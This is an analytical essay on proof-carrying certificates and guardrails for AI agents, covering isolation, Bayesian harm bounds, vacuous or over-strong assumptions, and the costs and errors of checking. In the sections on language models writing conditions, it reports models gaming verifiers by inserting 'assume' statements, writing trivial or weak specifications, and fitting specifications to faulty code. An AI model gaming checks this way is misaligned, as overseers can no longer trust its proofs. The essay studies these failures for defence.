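- the agent, including every process that runs for it, affects the world, the Airlock's records and running tools only through the calls that the Airlock executes;
- each tool receives only the input of the call from the agent, and that input is fixed when the call begins;
- what happens during the call doesn't depend on the agent's computation or internal state.

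The isolation lemma compares an agent's call to a tool with a reference execution, in which the same tool runs with the same input while no agent is running. Under the assumption, the agent does not change the world, the records or the tool's internal state at any moment of the call, and their next values depend only on their current values and the fixed input. The same sequence of events could therefore have happened in a reference execution. If engineers have shown that a tool's model covers all reference executions, that model also covers every call by every agent, including a hostile one.

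The engineers still need assumptions about other people, services and the host computer, because the lemma leaves them all active in the reference executions. Isolating the agent doesn't prevent a hotel from changing its price on its own, for example. Sometimes the Airlock can instead take control of the thing that needs protection, as it does when it holds the passport, but it can't protect copies that the family sent to someone else last year.

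An isolated agent can still do harm through the calls it is permitted to make. If a tool lets the agent write freely to a hotel clerk, the text is a fixed input and the isolation assumption can hold. But the tool's model must cover what the clerk might do after reading the message, and the same difficulty arises with chatbots.

Ciliberto and colleagues note that isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent could keep direct access to a service if the models covered everything the agent could do there and no proof relied on the agent's good behaviour. But in most cases, cutting a connection is probably easier than modelling every use of it.

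It can still be hard to confirm that the agent is isolated. A test can reveal a way out but can't show that no other exists, and in the AI evaluations of 2026 people believed that test machines were offline when they were not. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a sandbox that can't read the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. The sandbox has no network connection unless a contract permits one to the company that provides the agent's model. Before signing, the parties use remote attestation, a cryptographic report that identifies the software a machine is running.

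Dickson asks how anyone would know that the physical machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. The circuits might contain a defect or a hidden entry point, and a full inspection could mean taking the machine apart. A customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Remote attestation helps the customer check the software, but the customer then has to trust the hardware that produces the report.

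### Replacing a fixed model with probabilities

All of these methods start with a model and then give reasons to trust its assumptions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead consider many theories of the world without knowing which is true. Before an AI system acts, a guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the bound is too high.

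Each theory begins with a prior weight, which is its plausibility before any data arrive. The weights add up to 1. As observations come in, Bayes' rule raises the weights of theories that predicted them well and lowers the others. The guardrail then looks for theories that are still plausible and predict a high probability of harm.

We can see why this works in a simplified version of the argument. Suppose the true theory is on the list with prior weight w. For its weight to fall to δw, where δ is a small fraction, the weighted average of all the theories must have given the observations 1/δ times the probability that the true theory gave them. If the data come from the true theory, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's weight never falls below δw. In that case, the guardrail can take the highest probability of harm among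 theories whose weight is at least δw, and the true probability will be no higher.

Suppose w is at least 1% and δ is 5%, so that the guardrail has to consider every theory with a weight of at least 0.05%. Three theories remain:

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians here almost never cross | 97% | 0.1% |
| Pedestrians sometimes cross | 2.9% | 2% |
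| Pedestrians often cross at this hour | 0.1% | 30% |

The weighted average probability of harm is about 0.19%, so a system that allowed actions with an average risk below 1% would allow this one. The cautious guardrail uses 30% because the third theory's probability is still above the threshold, so it refuses the action. If further observations reduce that theory's probability to below 0.05%, the bound falls to 2%.

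This approach doesn't require anyone to choose one model as correct. It also handles some conditions that sensors can't measure, such as a pedestrian's next step, by giving them a probability. But the calculation is a serious practical obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact Bayesian inference over theories is typically intractable, and they hope that neural networks or sampling methods can approximate it more closely as computing power increases. An approximation might wrongly put the true theory below the threshold, so the guardrail would also need a bound on that error.

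The argument also requires the true theory to have a positive prior weight, and the threshold depends on how large that weight is. No check at the time of use can confirm that the weight is positive. Suppose pedestrians rarely cross, except in large numbers after matches at a nearby stadium, and no theory on the list accounts for the stadium. Through months without a match, the first theory in the table predicts almost everything correctly, and its weight approaches 100%. The weights still add up to 1, and the guardrail reports a low risk when the crowd starts to leave the first match.

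A test of past predictions can show that every theory on the list is doing badly. But if one theory does well, the true theory may still be missing from the list, because a false theory may predict perfectly until circumstances change. McCarthy's difficulty with the boat is similar, except that his list contains obstacles instead of theories.

A much longer list, such as one with every theory that a computer program could express, is more likely to include the true theory, but that theory's share of the prior weight may be tiny. If the share is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, the guardrail has to account for theories that the data have made extremely unlikely. Some of these will predict disaster for nearly any action, so the guardrail will block nearly everything until there is enough evidence to exclude them.

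## Who writes the conditions, and can a proof be made easy by assuming too much?

A person or an AI system has to write each condition, whether a sensor can test it or a guardrail can only estimate its probability. If the AI system proposing an action also writes the conditions on its own certificate, it can make the proof easier by assuming more.

As the bank withdrawal showed, a proof stays correct when its precondition becomes stricter. In general, if a condition A′ is stronger than A, a proof that A implies a guarantee G also proves that A′ implies G:

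if A′ ⇒ A and A ⇒ G, then A′ ⇒ G

The vehicle in the braking example is travelling at 10 m/s and is about to accelerate for half a second. The exact rule requires a gap of more than 20.375 m, and proving it takes some algebra. A simpler proof uses the fact that the vehicle never exceeds 11 m/s and stops after 3.25 seconds, so it can't cover more than 35.75 m. If the certificate assumes a gap of at least 36 m, the proof needs only that one multiplication. The simpler proof is correct, and engineers often simplify in this way, but it doesn't apply when a truck is 25 m ahead.

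The proof is even easier if we assume that the truck will drive off before the vehicle reaches it. It then needs no arithmetic, because the assumption already includes most of what the proof is meant to guarantee.

### Vacuous certificates

In the extreme case, the conditions contradict each other. No gap is both larger than 30 m and smaller than 20 m, so a certificate that assumes both covers no situation. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the vehicle may accelerate at any rate for any length of time. A checker will still accept this vacuous certificate.

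A reviewer would notice that contradiction, but others can be spread over several documents. Suppose the certificate for a hotel booking assumes that the hotel charges exactly the recorded 900 euros, while the world model states that every hotel in the city adds a tourist tax that the records leave out. Each statement looks reasonable on its own, but they contradict each other, so a prover could derive from them that the whole trip costs less than 100 euros.

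Hardware engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s. They used model checkers, programs that explore every state a design can reach, to test formulas such as "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement". A circuit in which no request ever occurs satisfies that formula vacuously, and the only reason no request occurs may be that the engineers' assumptions about the inputs rule requests out. In 1997 Ilan Beer and co-authors at IBM reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. This is one group's summary of its own work, but 20% is a high rate for engineers who were not trying to make the proofs easy.

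Beer and co-authors developed a method for detecting vacuity in a limited class of formulas, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended it to a much larger class. The method replaces one part of the formula with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then repeats the check. In the example, the engineers replace "an acknowledgement follows" with "false", so the formula holds only if no request ever occurs. If the circuit still passes, the first pass did not depend on the acknowledgement. If it fails, the model checker produces a run containing a request, which the engineers can inspect.

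The same test works for a certificate. We replace G with "false" and try to prove that the conditions imply it. If a proof exists, the conditions can never all be true at once. If the search runs out of time without finding a proof, we still don't know whether they can. The test also doesn't catch the 36 m condition, which is too strong but can be satisfied.

### What language models do when they write conditions

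Most of the recent evidence on AI systems concerns programs rather than actions in the world. A language model writes code in Dafny, Lean or Rust, and a verifier (Verus, for Rust) checks the code against a precondition and a postcondition. In some experiments the model also writes those conditions.

#### Unproved assumptions

The crudest shortcut is to tell the verifier to assume a statement without proof. In an example from *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a model had to prove that a function correctly reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model put the statement it was supposed to prove inside an `assume` command, and the verifier, Verus, accepted the proof. The paper calls such additions a common pattern of cheating and guards against them by comparing where keywords such as `assume` occur in the program before and after the model's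 edits.

Other benchmarks have similar checks. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked them for code with proofs. A script rejected `assume(false)` and Lean's placeholder `sorry`, and models could not replace a postcondition with `ensures true`, which any program satisfies. The researchers also expected that a model might open a comment in one block and close it in another, which would comment out the specification in between, but no model did. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A success had to pass both the script and the verifier, so these rates don't measure how often models tried to cheat.

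#### Missing and trivial specifications

How often a model writes an empty specification seems to depend heavily on the set-up. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny as a step toward Python. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 164 short exercises, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

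These results may be so poor simply because the model copied the format of the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that their test checks only the form of a specification, so it rejects a meaningful postcondition that uses no defined name and accepts a named definition that is always true.

The paper's own system requires every certificate to refer to the separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of 1,080 fully verified programs on one set of Rust problems failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of 1,545 on another. The paper gives an example of how this can happen. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. But some of the failures may have other causes, such as faults in the translation to Rust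 or in the tests.

Trivial specifications were rare among the failures examined in *Re:Form* (2025), which trained models to write Dafny. Of 115 failures, 60 involved weak specifications, 51 involved specifications the verifier couldn't prove, and 4 involved trivial ones. Weak specifications seem to be the more persistent problem, and a search for `ensures true` won't find them.

#### Preconditions that exclude too much

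A precondition that is too strong is harder to notice, because the postcondition can look complete. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a precondition that admits only characters from "A" to "z", and the verifier accepted the specification even though the precondition excludes "+" and "~", which the method also handles.

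Running the precondition on inputs known to be valid can expose such faults. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, turn each specification into executable code and test it on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and incorrect outputs. In their example, a program searches a sorted list, but the precondition requires the numbers to strictly increase, so it rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Their test cases come from the competition site Codeforces and include inputs that competitors designed to break each other's solutions. The best model wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of 581 tasks, and other frontier models did so for 51 to 58%. When a language model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

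A stricter method compares the model's precondition with one that experts have approved. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) requires a proof that each implies the other. If P is the approved precondition and Q is the model's, proving "P implies Q" shows that Q excludes no valid input, and proving "Q implies P" shows that Q admits no invalid one. On the paper's 1,006 problems, GPT-5.5 produced correct code for 97.5% but a correct specification for only 57.2%.

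Excessive preconditions appear to account for a small part of these failures. A coding agent drafted most of the benchmark's own specifications. When pairs of experts reviewed the preconditions, they found 14 that needed correction, while tests and manual review found 73 incomplete postconditions. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports two incorrect preconditions in a benchmark of 188 tasks, along with 14 that differed harmlessly from the reference. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), three of 110 Dafny programs had faulty preconditions, and all three were too weak. (Comparisons between papers need some care. *VERINA* (2025) calls a precondition that excludes valid inputs "unsound", while Agarwal and colleagues call it "incomplete".)

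There is little evidence that models routinely narrow a precondition to make the proof easier, but programming exercises give them little opportunity to do so. An exercise normally states which inputs are valid, so the model can copy that condition and researchers can check the model's version against it. An agent dealing with hotels or pedestrians has no text that lists everything it may assume about them.

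Some evidence also suggests that a specification can be fitted to the thing it is supposed to check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) includes tests in which models wrote specifications for incorrect programs. Some of those specifications let the incorrect program pass, more often because the program had misled the model than because the specification was merely weak. *BRIDGE* (2025) also lists specifications "overly shaped by the implementation" among its limitations. Similarly, an agent that chooses an action before writing the conditions may describe circumstances in which the action would be safe, whether or not they are the actual ones.

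### Making an assumption false

A system can also satisfy "A implies G" by making A false through its own actions. This problem comes from reactive synthesis, in which a program automatically builds a controller from a specification. The specification usually has the form "if the environment behaves like this (A), the system will do that (G)".

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry parcels through an automatic door. The assumption A is that the door opens again and again. The guarantee G is that the robot delivers parcels again and again. The door can't open while the robot is pressed against it.

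| Strategy | A: the door keeps opening | G: parcels keep arriving | A implies G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait clear of the door and go through when it opens | True | True | True |
| Wait clear of the door and never go through | True | False | False |
| Stay pressed against the door | False | False | True |

The first and third strategies both satisfy the specification, so a synthesis program may return either. The third strategy's proof is correct even though the strategy delivers nothing. The proof also isn't vacuous in the earlier sense, because the door could have kept opening if the robot had stood somewhere else.

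In 2014 Roderick Bloem and co-authors proposed four goals for systems that rely on assumptions. The system should be correct whenever the assumptions hold. When they don't, it should still satisfy the guarantee as far as it can. It should keep trying even if the worst possible environment could defeat it. It should also help the environment satisfy the assumptions where it can. Staying pressed against the door meets the first goal but clearly fails the last. Bloem and co-authors reviewed the existing synthesis methods and argued that each fell short of at least one goal, so their paper is better read as a list of requirements than as a solution.

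Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck gave an algorithm for part of the problem in 2019. They require the controller to be non-conflicting, meaning that the environment must always remain able to fulfil its recurring obligations, such as opening the door again. This rules out the third strategy but still allows the first. The algorithm covers a widely used class of specifications in which recurring events on one side must lead to recurring events on the other. It is somewhat more complicated than the standard algorithm for that class, but as the problem gets larger, the running times of both grow at the same rate.

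The remedy works only if the model includes the way the system interferes. If the modelers forgot that the robot can block the door, the third strategy looks non-conflicting.

When an agent's actions are certified one at a time, one action may undermine an assumption in the certificate for the next. For example, the first action could switch off a bank's spending alerts, while the second action's certificate assumes that an alert will arrive if the account runs low. Each proof might be correct on its own. A check just before the second action would catch the problem if it tested the alerts themselves, but not if it only read a record that they were on. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* relies on its isolation assumption and tool models to deal with such interference.

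### Limiting what the prover can assume

The simplest defense is to keep the prover from writing the statement it has to prove, as the Airlock does in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Xie and colleagues do the same when they test proof writing alone, and they reject any answer that alters the specification or the code. This works well for a payment, where a trusted program can work out the statement from the amount and the budget. It is harder when different actions depend on different facts about the world, because the program would have to know which facts matter for each action.

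The agent could instead choose its conditions from an approved vocabulary. For the vehicle, the vocabulary might contain "the gap is at least x" and "the brakes achieve at least y", each with a sensor that can test it. The agent fills in the numbers. It can't assume that the truck will drive off, because the vocabulary has no phrase for that. It can still choose a needlessly large x, or combine approved conditions that contradict each other.

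Requiring a witness state exposes the contradictions. The agent has to supply one complete set of values, and a program checks that they satisfy every condition. If the conditions require a gap that is both larger than 30 m and smaller than 20 m, no such values exist. The values must also satisfy the world model, because otherwise the contradiction between the 900-euro charge and the tourist tax would go unnoticed. Xie and colleagues in effect produce many witnesses for each problem, using a verified program to generate test inputs that provably satisfy the precondition. This would be impossible if no input could satisfy it.

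A witness shows that the conditions can hold, but not that they are likely to. For example, a gap of 40 m is a valid witness for the 36 m condition, even if such gaps are rare.

#### Computing the weakest assumption

A program can remove excessive assumptions by computing the weakest one that is sufficient. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

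Proving anything precise about the network and the camera together is infeasible, so the researchers left both out. They modelled the controller and the aircraft, and allowed the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. A program then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find which sequences of estimates could lead to them. The weakest assumption allows every other sequence. A network keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if its estimates satisfy that assumption, so the assumption requires no more than safety does.

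The resulting assumption is more permissive than an engineer might expect. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, but the network reports that it is to the left and pointing right. The controller still steers straight ahead, so the mistake is harmless and the assumption allows it. Requiring the network to always be accurate would have been far too strong a condition.

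The assumptions were also small. In the coarsest version, with three positions and three angles, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 positions, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the computation took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

The researchers used the assumption as a monitor that stops the system when the network produces a forbidden sequence. The true position may not be available while the aircraft is moving, so they computed a version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. This version must be stricter, because the same estimate can be harmless in one position and dangerous in another. For some systems, no assumption about the estimates alone would be enough.

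Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated how often the monitor would intervene by measuring the network's errors on 11,108 images and putting the frequencies into a probabilistic model. With the monitor in place, the modelled aircraft never became unsafe. But the probability that the network would violate the assumption rose toward 1 as the run got longer, although much more slowly for a more accurate network. So even the weakest assumption doesn't prevent interruptions. It is also the weakest only for the modelled aircraft. If the real aircraft turns more slowly on a wet taxiway, the assumption may permit a sequence that takes it off the edge.

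### Strict and lax checking

The harm from an excessive assumption depends on what happens after the checker accepts the proof. With strict checking, the system acts only once every condition has been established, and it treats an undecided condition as false. If the certificate assumes a gap of 36 m and the truck is 25 m ahead, the vehicle doesn't accelerate, even though 20.375 m would have been enough to accelerate safely. A vacuous certificate can never authorize anything, because no accurate set of measurements satisfies its conditions.

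With lax checking, the system acts as soon as the checker accepts the proof, and it logs the conditions without checking whether they hold. Suppose the truck is only 15 m ahead. The certificate, which assumes a gap of 36 m, is still valid, so the vehicle accelerates and hits the truck at about 6.6 m/s. The records will contain a correct proof that the action was safe for a 36 m gap.

The two policies also give the prover different incentives. Under strict checking, an agent can act only if it finds conditions that are true and that someone can confirm, so each unnecessary assumption makes a refusal more likely. Under lax checking, the easiest proof works as well as any other, and it is often the one that assumes the most.

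Many real systems would probably test the conditions for which they have sensors and accept the rest untested. An agent that can't complete a proof from measurable conditions could then add a condition that nobody measures to fill the gap in the proof. For example, it could start from the measured conditions that the truck is 25 m away and the road is dry, then assume that the truck will leave within two seconds. Refusing every condition of this kind would prevent this, but it would also rule out "the pedestrian will stay on the pavement", an assumption that most city driving depends on.

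## How does the cost of checking conditions grow with the number of outputs?

Under strict checking, someone or something has to verify again before every action that the conditions hold. The total work of checking therefore grows with the number of actions, whereas the audit of the world model happens only once.

### When certificates pay off

Suppose it takes A hours to audit a world model. After that, each certified output takes r hours of residual checking, such as measuring a gap or confirming a price. The alternative is to have somebody review each output directly, without a model or a certificate, which takes d hours. For N outputs, the totals are:

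certificates: A + rN

direct review: dN

Certificates are cheaper once N is larger than A/(d − r). If r is at least as large as d, they are never cheaper.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The audit takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, and direct review takes half an hour per output.

| Residual checking per output (r) | Outputs needed to break even | Cost of certificates for 100,000 outputs | Share of the cost of direct review |
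|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 4,000 | 2,000 hours | 4% |
| 0.25 hours | 8,000 | 27,000 hours | 54% |
| 0.45 hours | 40,000 | 47,000 hours | 94% |
| 0.5 hours | Never | 52,000 hours | 104% |

As N grows, the audit takes up a smaller share of the total time, and the ratio of checking time with certificates to direct review time approaches r/d. With r at 0.25 hours, certificates can never save more than half the time of direct review, however many outputs share the audit. Cutting r from 0.25 to 0.2 hours would save 5,000 hours over 100,000 outputs, more than the audit takes.

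This model is crude because it leaves out the effort of finding proofs and the benefit lost by refusing safe actions, and treats every output alike. In practice, r is an average over easy and hard cases. If a program settles 95% of outputs in almost no time and passes the other 5% to a person who needs half an hour for each, r is about 0.025 hours and the break-even point is about 4,200 outputs.

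### What the checks cost

Running a checker usually takes very little time. In the tests reported in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, the solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average to evaluate an agent's action, or 44 seconds for 100,000 actions. A language model acting as a judge took 15.3 seconds on average, or about 424 hours for the same number of actions. The paper gives 2.29 milliseconds as the solver's worst case, but this is a 99th percentile, so about 1,000 of the 100,000 checks could take longer.

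Larger proofs can be slower to check. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a formal language for scientific arguments, reports a median of about 630 microseconds to process one record, but cautions that this shows low overhead on small inputs, not scalability. Checking time became a problem in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), where AI agents wrote proofs about part of a file-compression library. A step that is slow in one proof becomes prohibitive when it runs across hundreds of goals and every time an agent retries. The researchers had agents rewrite the proofs, which made most of the rewritten files at least 30% faster to check and cut one kind of step from tens of seconds to milliseconds.

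A system can also reserve its slow checks for doubtful cases. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) first runs quick checks on the record of where an action's data came from, which take less than 10 milliseconds for a typical task. It sends only 3.1% of actions to a language model. Sending every action would add 2.4 seconds per task, but the filter reduces the average to 0.073 seconds.

Most of these figures leave out the work of finding out whether a recorded fact is true. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) includes some of this work, because it tests whether a web page has changed since a browser agent planned its click. The test adds less than 0.05 seconds to each decision, while the agent's own reasoning takes 5 to 15 seconds. Other facts take much longer to establish. If someone has to make a three-minute call to a hotel about fees for each booking, 100,000 bookings require 5,000 hours of calls, however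 fast the proof checker is.

Ciliberto and colleagues leave the evaluation to later work. It would measure how long it takes to find and check proofs, how often agents can reuse earlier results, and how many requests expire before approval. It would also measure the resources needed to write contracts, run the control step and use outside services, compared with other safeguards on the same tasks. They want completed tasks reported alongside violations and refusals, so that a system can't look successful by refusing everything.

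### Errors across many outputs

Checks are also sometimes wrong. The worst kind of error is a false acceptance, in which the system accepts an output although one of its conditions is false. Suppose a condition is false for 1% of outputs and the check misses 1% of those cases. The false-acceptance rate is 1 in 10,000, so we should expect 10 false acceptances in 100,000 outputs. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000.

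To keep the chance of any error across 100,000 outputs near 1%, the error rate per output has to be about 1 in 10 million. It would be hard to show by testing that a check is this reliable. Even with no failures, it would take about 30 million independent tests, or 300 times the number of outputs, to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million.

Most certificates have several conditions, and the union bound shows how their errors add up. If F₁ to Fₖ are the possible failures, then

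P(at least one failure) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₖ)

The chance of at least one false acceptance is no more than the sum of the false-acceptance rates of all the checks. This holds whether or not the failures are independent, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. With five conditions per output, 100,000 outputs require 500,000 checks. To keep the sum at or below 1%, each check can have a false-acceptance rate of at most 1 in 50 million, if all the rates are equal. The sum can overstate the risk. If the five conditions for an output only ever fail together, the real chance of an error is at most a fifth of the sum.

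### When a shared condition is wrong

Errors are distributed differently when every certificate shares a condition, such as a payment provider enforcing its spending limits. If a deployment has 100,000 certificates and there is a 1% chance that the provider doesn't enforce the limits at all, the expected number of certificates with a false condition is 1,000. That is the same as if each certificate had an independent 1% chance of error. But independent errors would give nearly every deployment about 1,000 certificates with a false condition, while the shared condition gives a deployment a 99% chance of having none and a 1% chance of having 100,000.

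Better checks on individual outputs can't reduce the risk from the provider. If that risk is 1% and the risk from the checks totals 1% across all outputs, the union bound for the whole deployment is 2%, and perfect checks would only lower it to 1%.

An operator can recheck a shared condition at intervals. If it takes two hours to test whether the provider still enforces its limits, testing after every 1,000 outputs adds 0.002 hours to r, but up to 1,000 actions may go ahead before anyone notices a change. Testing after every 100 outputs adds 0.02 hours and lowers that maximum to 100 actions. Testing before every output would take four times as long as reviewing the output directly.

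### Certifying a whole envelope

One way to lower r is to prove a single certificate for a range of circumstances instead of a new one for each action. The system then only has to test whether the current circumstances are within that range. The braking formula already works like this, since the vehicle only enters its current speed and gap.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for financial agents. The proofs and formal policies are ready before the system starts, and during operation a checker only checks simple statements, such as whether a trade is within a capital limit. The paper claims this takes less than a millisecond, but the figure comes from earlier work.

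*PerMIT* (2026) presents a design for protecting the stored memory of AI agents. It proves its guarantee for every starting state that satisfies an invariant, a property that the system keeps true as it runs, so nobody needs a new proof each time the memory changes. According to the paper, Lean's proof checking doesn't establish that the deployed system behaves like the model, so the operator needs another reason to believe that it does.

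An envelope that is both safe and useful can be hard to find. Suppose one proof shows that ten payments of at most 200 euros each, including fees, stay within a 2,000-euro budget. The system can then approve each payment by counting and comparing amounts, but it has to refuse a 900-euro hotel booking even if the agent has spent nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues object similarly to fixed permission rules, because whoever writes them has to anticipate every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. They prefer a separate proof for each call, which lets the agent divide the budget as it likes but requires more work for each output.

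The two approaches can be combined. If 90% of outputs fall within an envelope and take 0.01 hours each, and the other 10% need individual checks of 0.45 hours, then r averages 0.054 hours. In the illustrative model, certificates then break even after about 4,500 outputs instead of 40,000. This doesn't count the time needed to prove the envelope, and a mistake in that proof's assumptions would be shared by all the outputs that rely on it.

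### Letting one action's result support the next

Another way to save checks is to use what one action's certificate proves as the starting condition for the next. In Hoare's notation:

if {P} a {Q} and {Q} b {R}, then {P} a, then b {R}

If P is true at the start and both actions run as described, nobody has to measure Q in between. Koomullil builds this into a structure called a TrajectoryCertificate, which contains a list of ActionCertificates. The recorded state at the start of each step must equal the recorded state at the end of the previous one. For example, if an agent may delete five files and the first step deletes one, the second step must start with one deletion used. Lean rejects the trajectory if any step breaks its rules or starts from a different state.

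However, the equality is between two records, which may both be wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent reads its bank balance once and then calculates each new balance from its own payments. If the bank can add an unrecorded fee of up to 2 euros per payment, the record may be up to 50 euros too high after 25 payments. An agent that always keeps 50 euros in reserve can make 25 payments before it has to read the balance again. If each reading takes 0.1 hours, reading once every 25 payments instead of for every payment reduces the reading time from 0.1 to 0.004 hours per payment.

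That works only if the drift has a known limit. If a relative spends 300 euros from the same account, the reserve is gone at once, and the agent may not find out for another 20 payments. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* avoids this kind of drift by taking a new reading at the end of every operation, but this requires more readings.

Errors may also multiply along a chain. Koomullil derives a limit for successive stages of a language-model pipeline. If stage i tolerates errors smaller than mᵢ and multiplies them by up to gᵢ, the error at the start must be smaller than each of

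m₁, m₂/g₁, m₃/(g₁g₂), …

If three stages each tolerate errors below 8 and double them, the initial error must be below 8 for the first stage, below 4 for the second and below 2 for the third, so it must be below 2 to satisfy all three. Lean has checked the proof for two stages, but the general case has only a written proof.

How often a fact needs a new check depends on how it can change. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish several cases, which suggest different amounts of checking:

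| Kind of fact | Example | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| A record protected from outside changes | The Airlock's list of payment instructions | Whether the protection still works |
| A past event | The hotel issued a confirmation | Nothing, because later events can't make it untrue |
| A commitment that expires | A temporary reservation | The time, and whether the hotel still honours its commitments |
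| A quantity that changes at a limited rate | The charge for a metered service | The quantity, before the safety margin runs out |
| Something outside anyone's control | A flight that may be cancelled | Its current status, with a plan for each outcome |

A simpler rule is to put a time limit on each certificate. Koomullil suggests illustrative limits of one hour for an agent's action, 24 hours for clinical advice and 30 days for answers to a company's internal questions. The design records an expiry time but leaves enforcement to a separate policy, so an expired record can still carry the verdict "certified". One hour may be reasonable for a certificate that depends on who owns a file, but the certificate for the accelerating vehicle was valid for only about 0.46 seconds.

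### Reusing modules

The modules that Ciliberto and colleagues propose mainly reduce the work of establishing shared conditions. For example, contracts can reuse results about their payment module. Its routine records every payment instruction in a protected register before sending it, because the provider may charge the account as soon as it receives the instruction. The routine keeps the entry even if the request times out, since the provider may still act on the request. If nothing else can alter the register or issue instructions, the register includes every instruction that could lead to a charge. A result about a payment's maximum cost could also shorten the proofs for individual calls.

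To combine modules, engineers need to know what can happen in one while another is working, so each module includes a model of what may change while it is idle. For instance, the merchant may still charge an earlier payment during a hotel booking, so the payment module's idle model has to include that possibility. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if the effects of every combined tool stay within the effects assumed for each module, the modules' separate guarantees also hold for the combination.

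The saving could be large. Suppose an industry uses 10 payment modules and 20 booking modules in all 200 possible pairs. At 200 hours per pair, separate audits would take 40,000 hours. If each module takes 100 hours and each compatibility check takes 5, the total is 4,000 hours. If the modules interact so much that each compatibility check takes 100 hours, the total rises to 23,000. (These numbers are also invented.)

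Modules can interact even if they keep separate records. Suppose the booking routine uses the payment module's credentials to pay a deposit directly. The routine never touches the payment register, but the register is now missing the instruction for that deposit. The engineers have to revise one of the modules or analyse the two together. The WPA2 attack exploited a similar gap between two separately proved parts.

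Each new contract still needs its own proofs that it starts correctly, that its control step keeps it compliant, and that its clauses protect what they should. A popular module also adds another shared condition, because if the payment provider can bypass the module's protections, every contract that uses the module may be affected.

### Rechecking only what a change affects

An audit eventually goes out of date. If changes force experts to repeat the 2,000-hour audit after every 10,000 outputs, this adds 0.2 hours of work per output. With r at 0.25 hours, the total is 0.45 hours, which is only 10% less than direct review. If the experts could limit each repeat audit to a tenth of the original work, the total would be 0.27 hours.

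Ciliberto and colleagues propose limiting the review by arranging a contract's conditions in a tree, with the overall guarantee at the top and the conditions that support it below. For each condition, the parties record whether it rests on a proof, on someone's commitment, on measures that reduce the risk, such as testing, or on a risk they have accepted. If a payment provider changes its access policy, reviewers can follow the branches from that condition to the contracts that depend on it. If only 6 of 40 contracts use the provider, the other 34 can probably stay as they are.

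Some of the affected contracts may already be closed, and a review of only active contracts would miss them. Charges can still arrive after a contract ends, and the recorded spending limits protect the family only while the provider continues to respect them.

Rerunning the proofs is usually quick. Koomullil's collection of 46 checked declarations takes about 10 seconds to build on ordinary hardware, once the mathematical library is in place. But somebody also has to notice that the provider has changed its policy and examine the new one, which is likely to take much longer.

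The tree also contains only the dependencies someone recorded. Verdi's proof left out memory use, so a tree based on that proof would not have led reviewers to check it. Ciliberto and colleagues add that the tree identifies which arguments a change affects, but the failure itself may spread to other modules through their interactions. Some changes, such as a fault in the proof checker, affect everything, so the tree saves no work.

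### When many actions need checking at once

Demand for checks can surge even when checking takes little work on average. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The case did not involve formal certificates, but Waymo's vehicles relied on checks by people.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation that they are making the safest choice. During one power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo then temporarily paused its service. It says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment, and that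 they had worked well in smaller outages.

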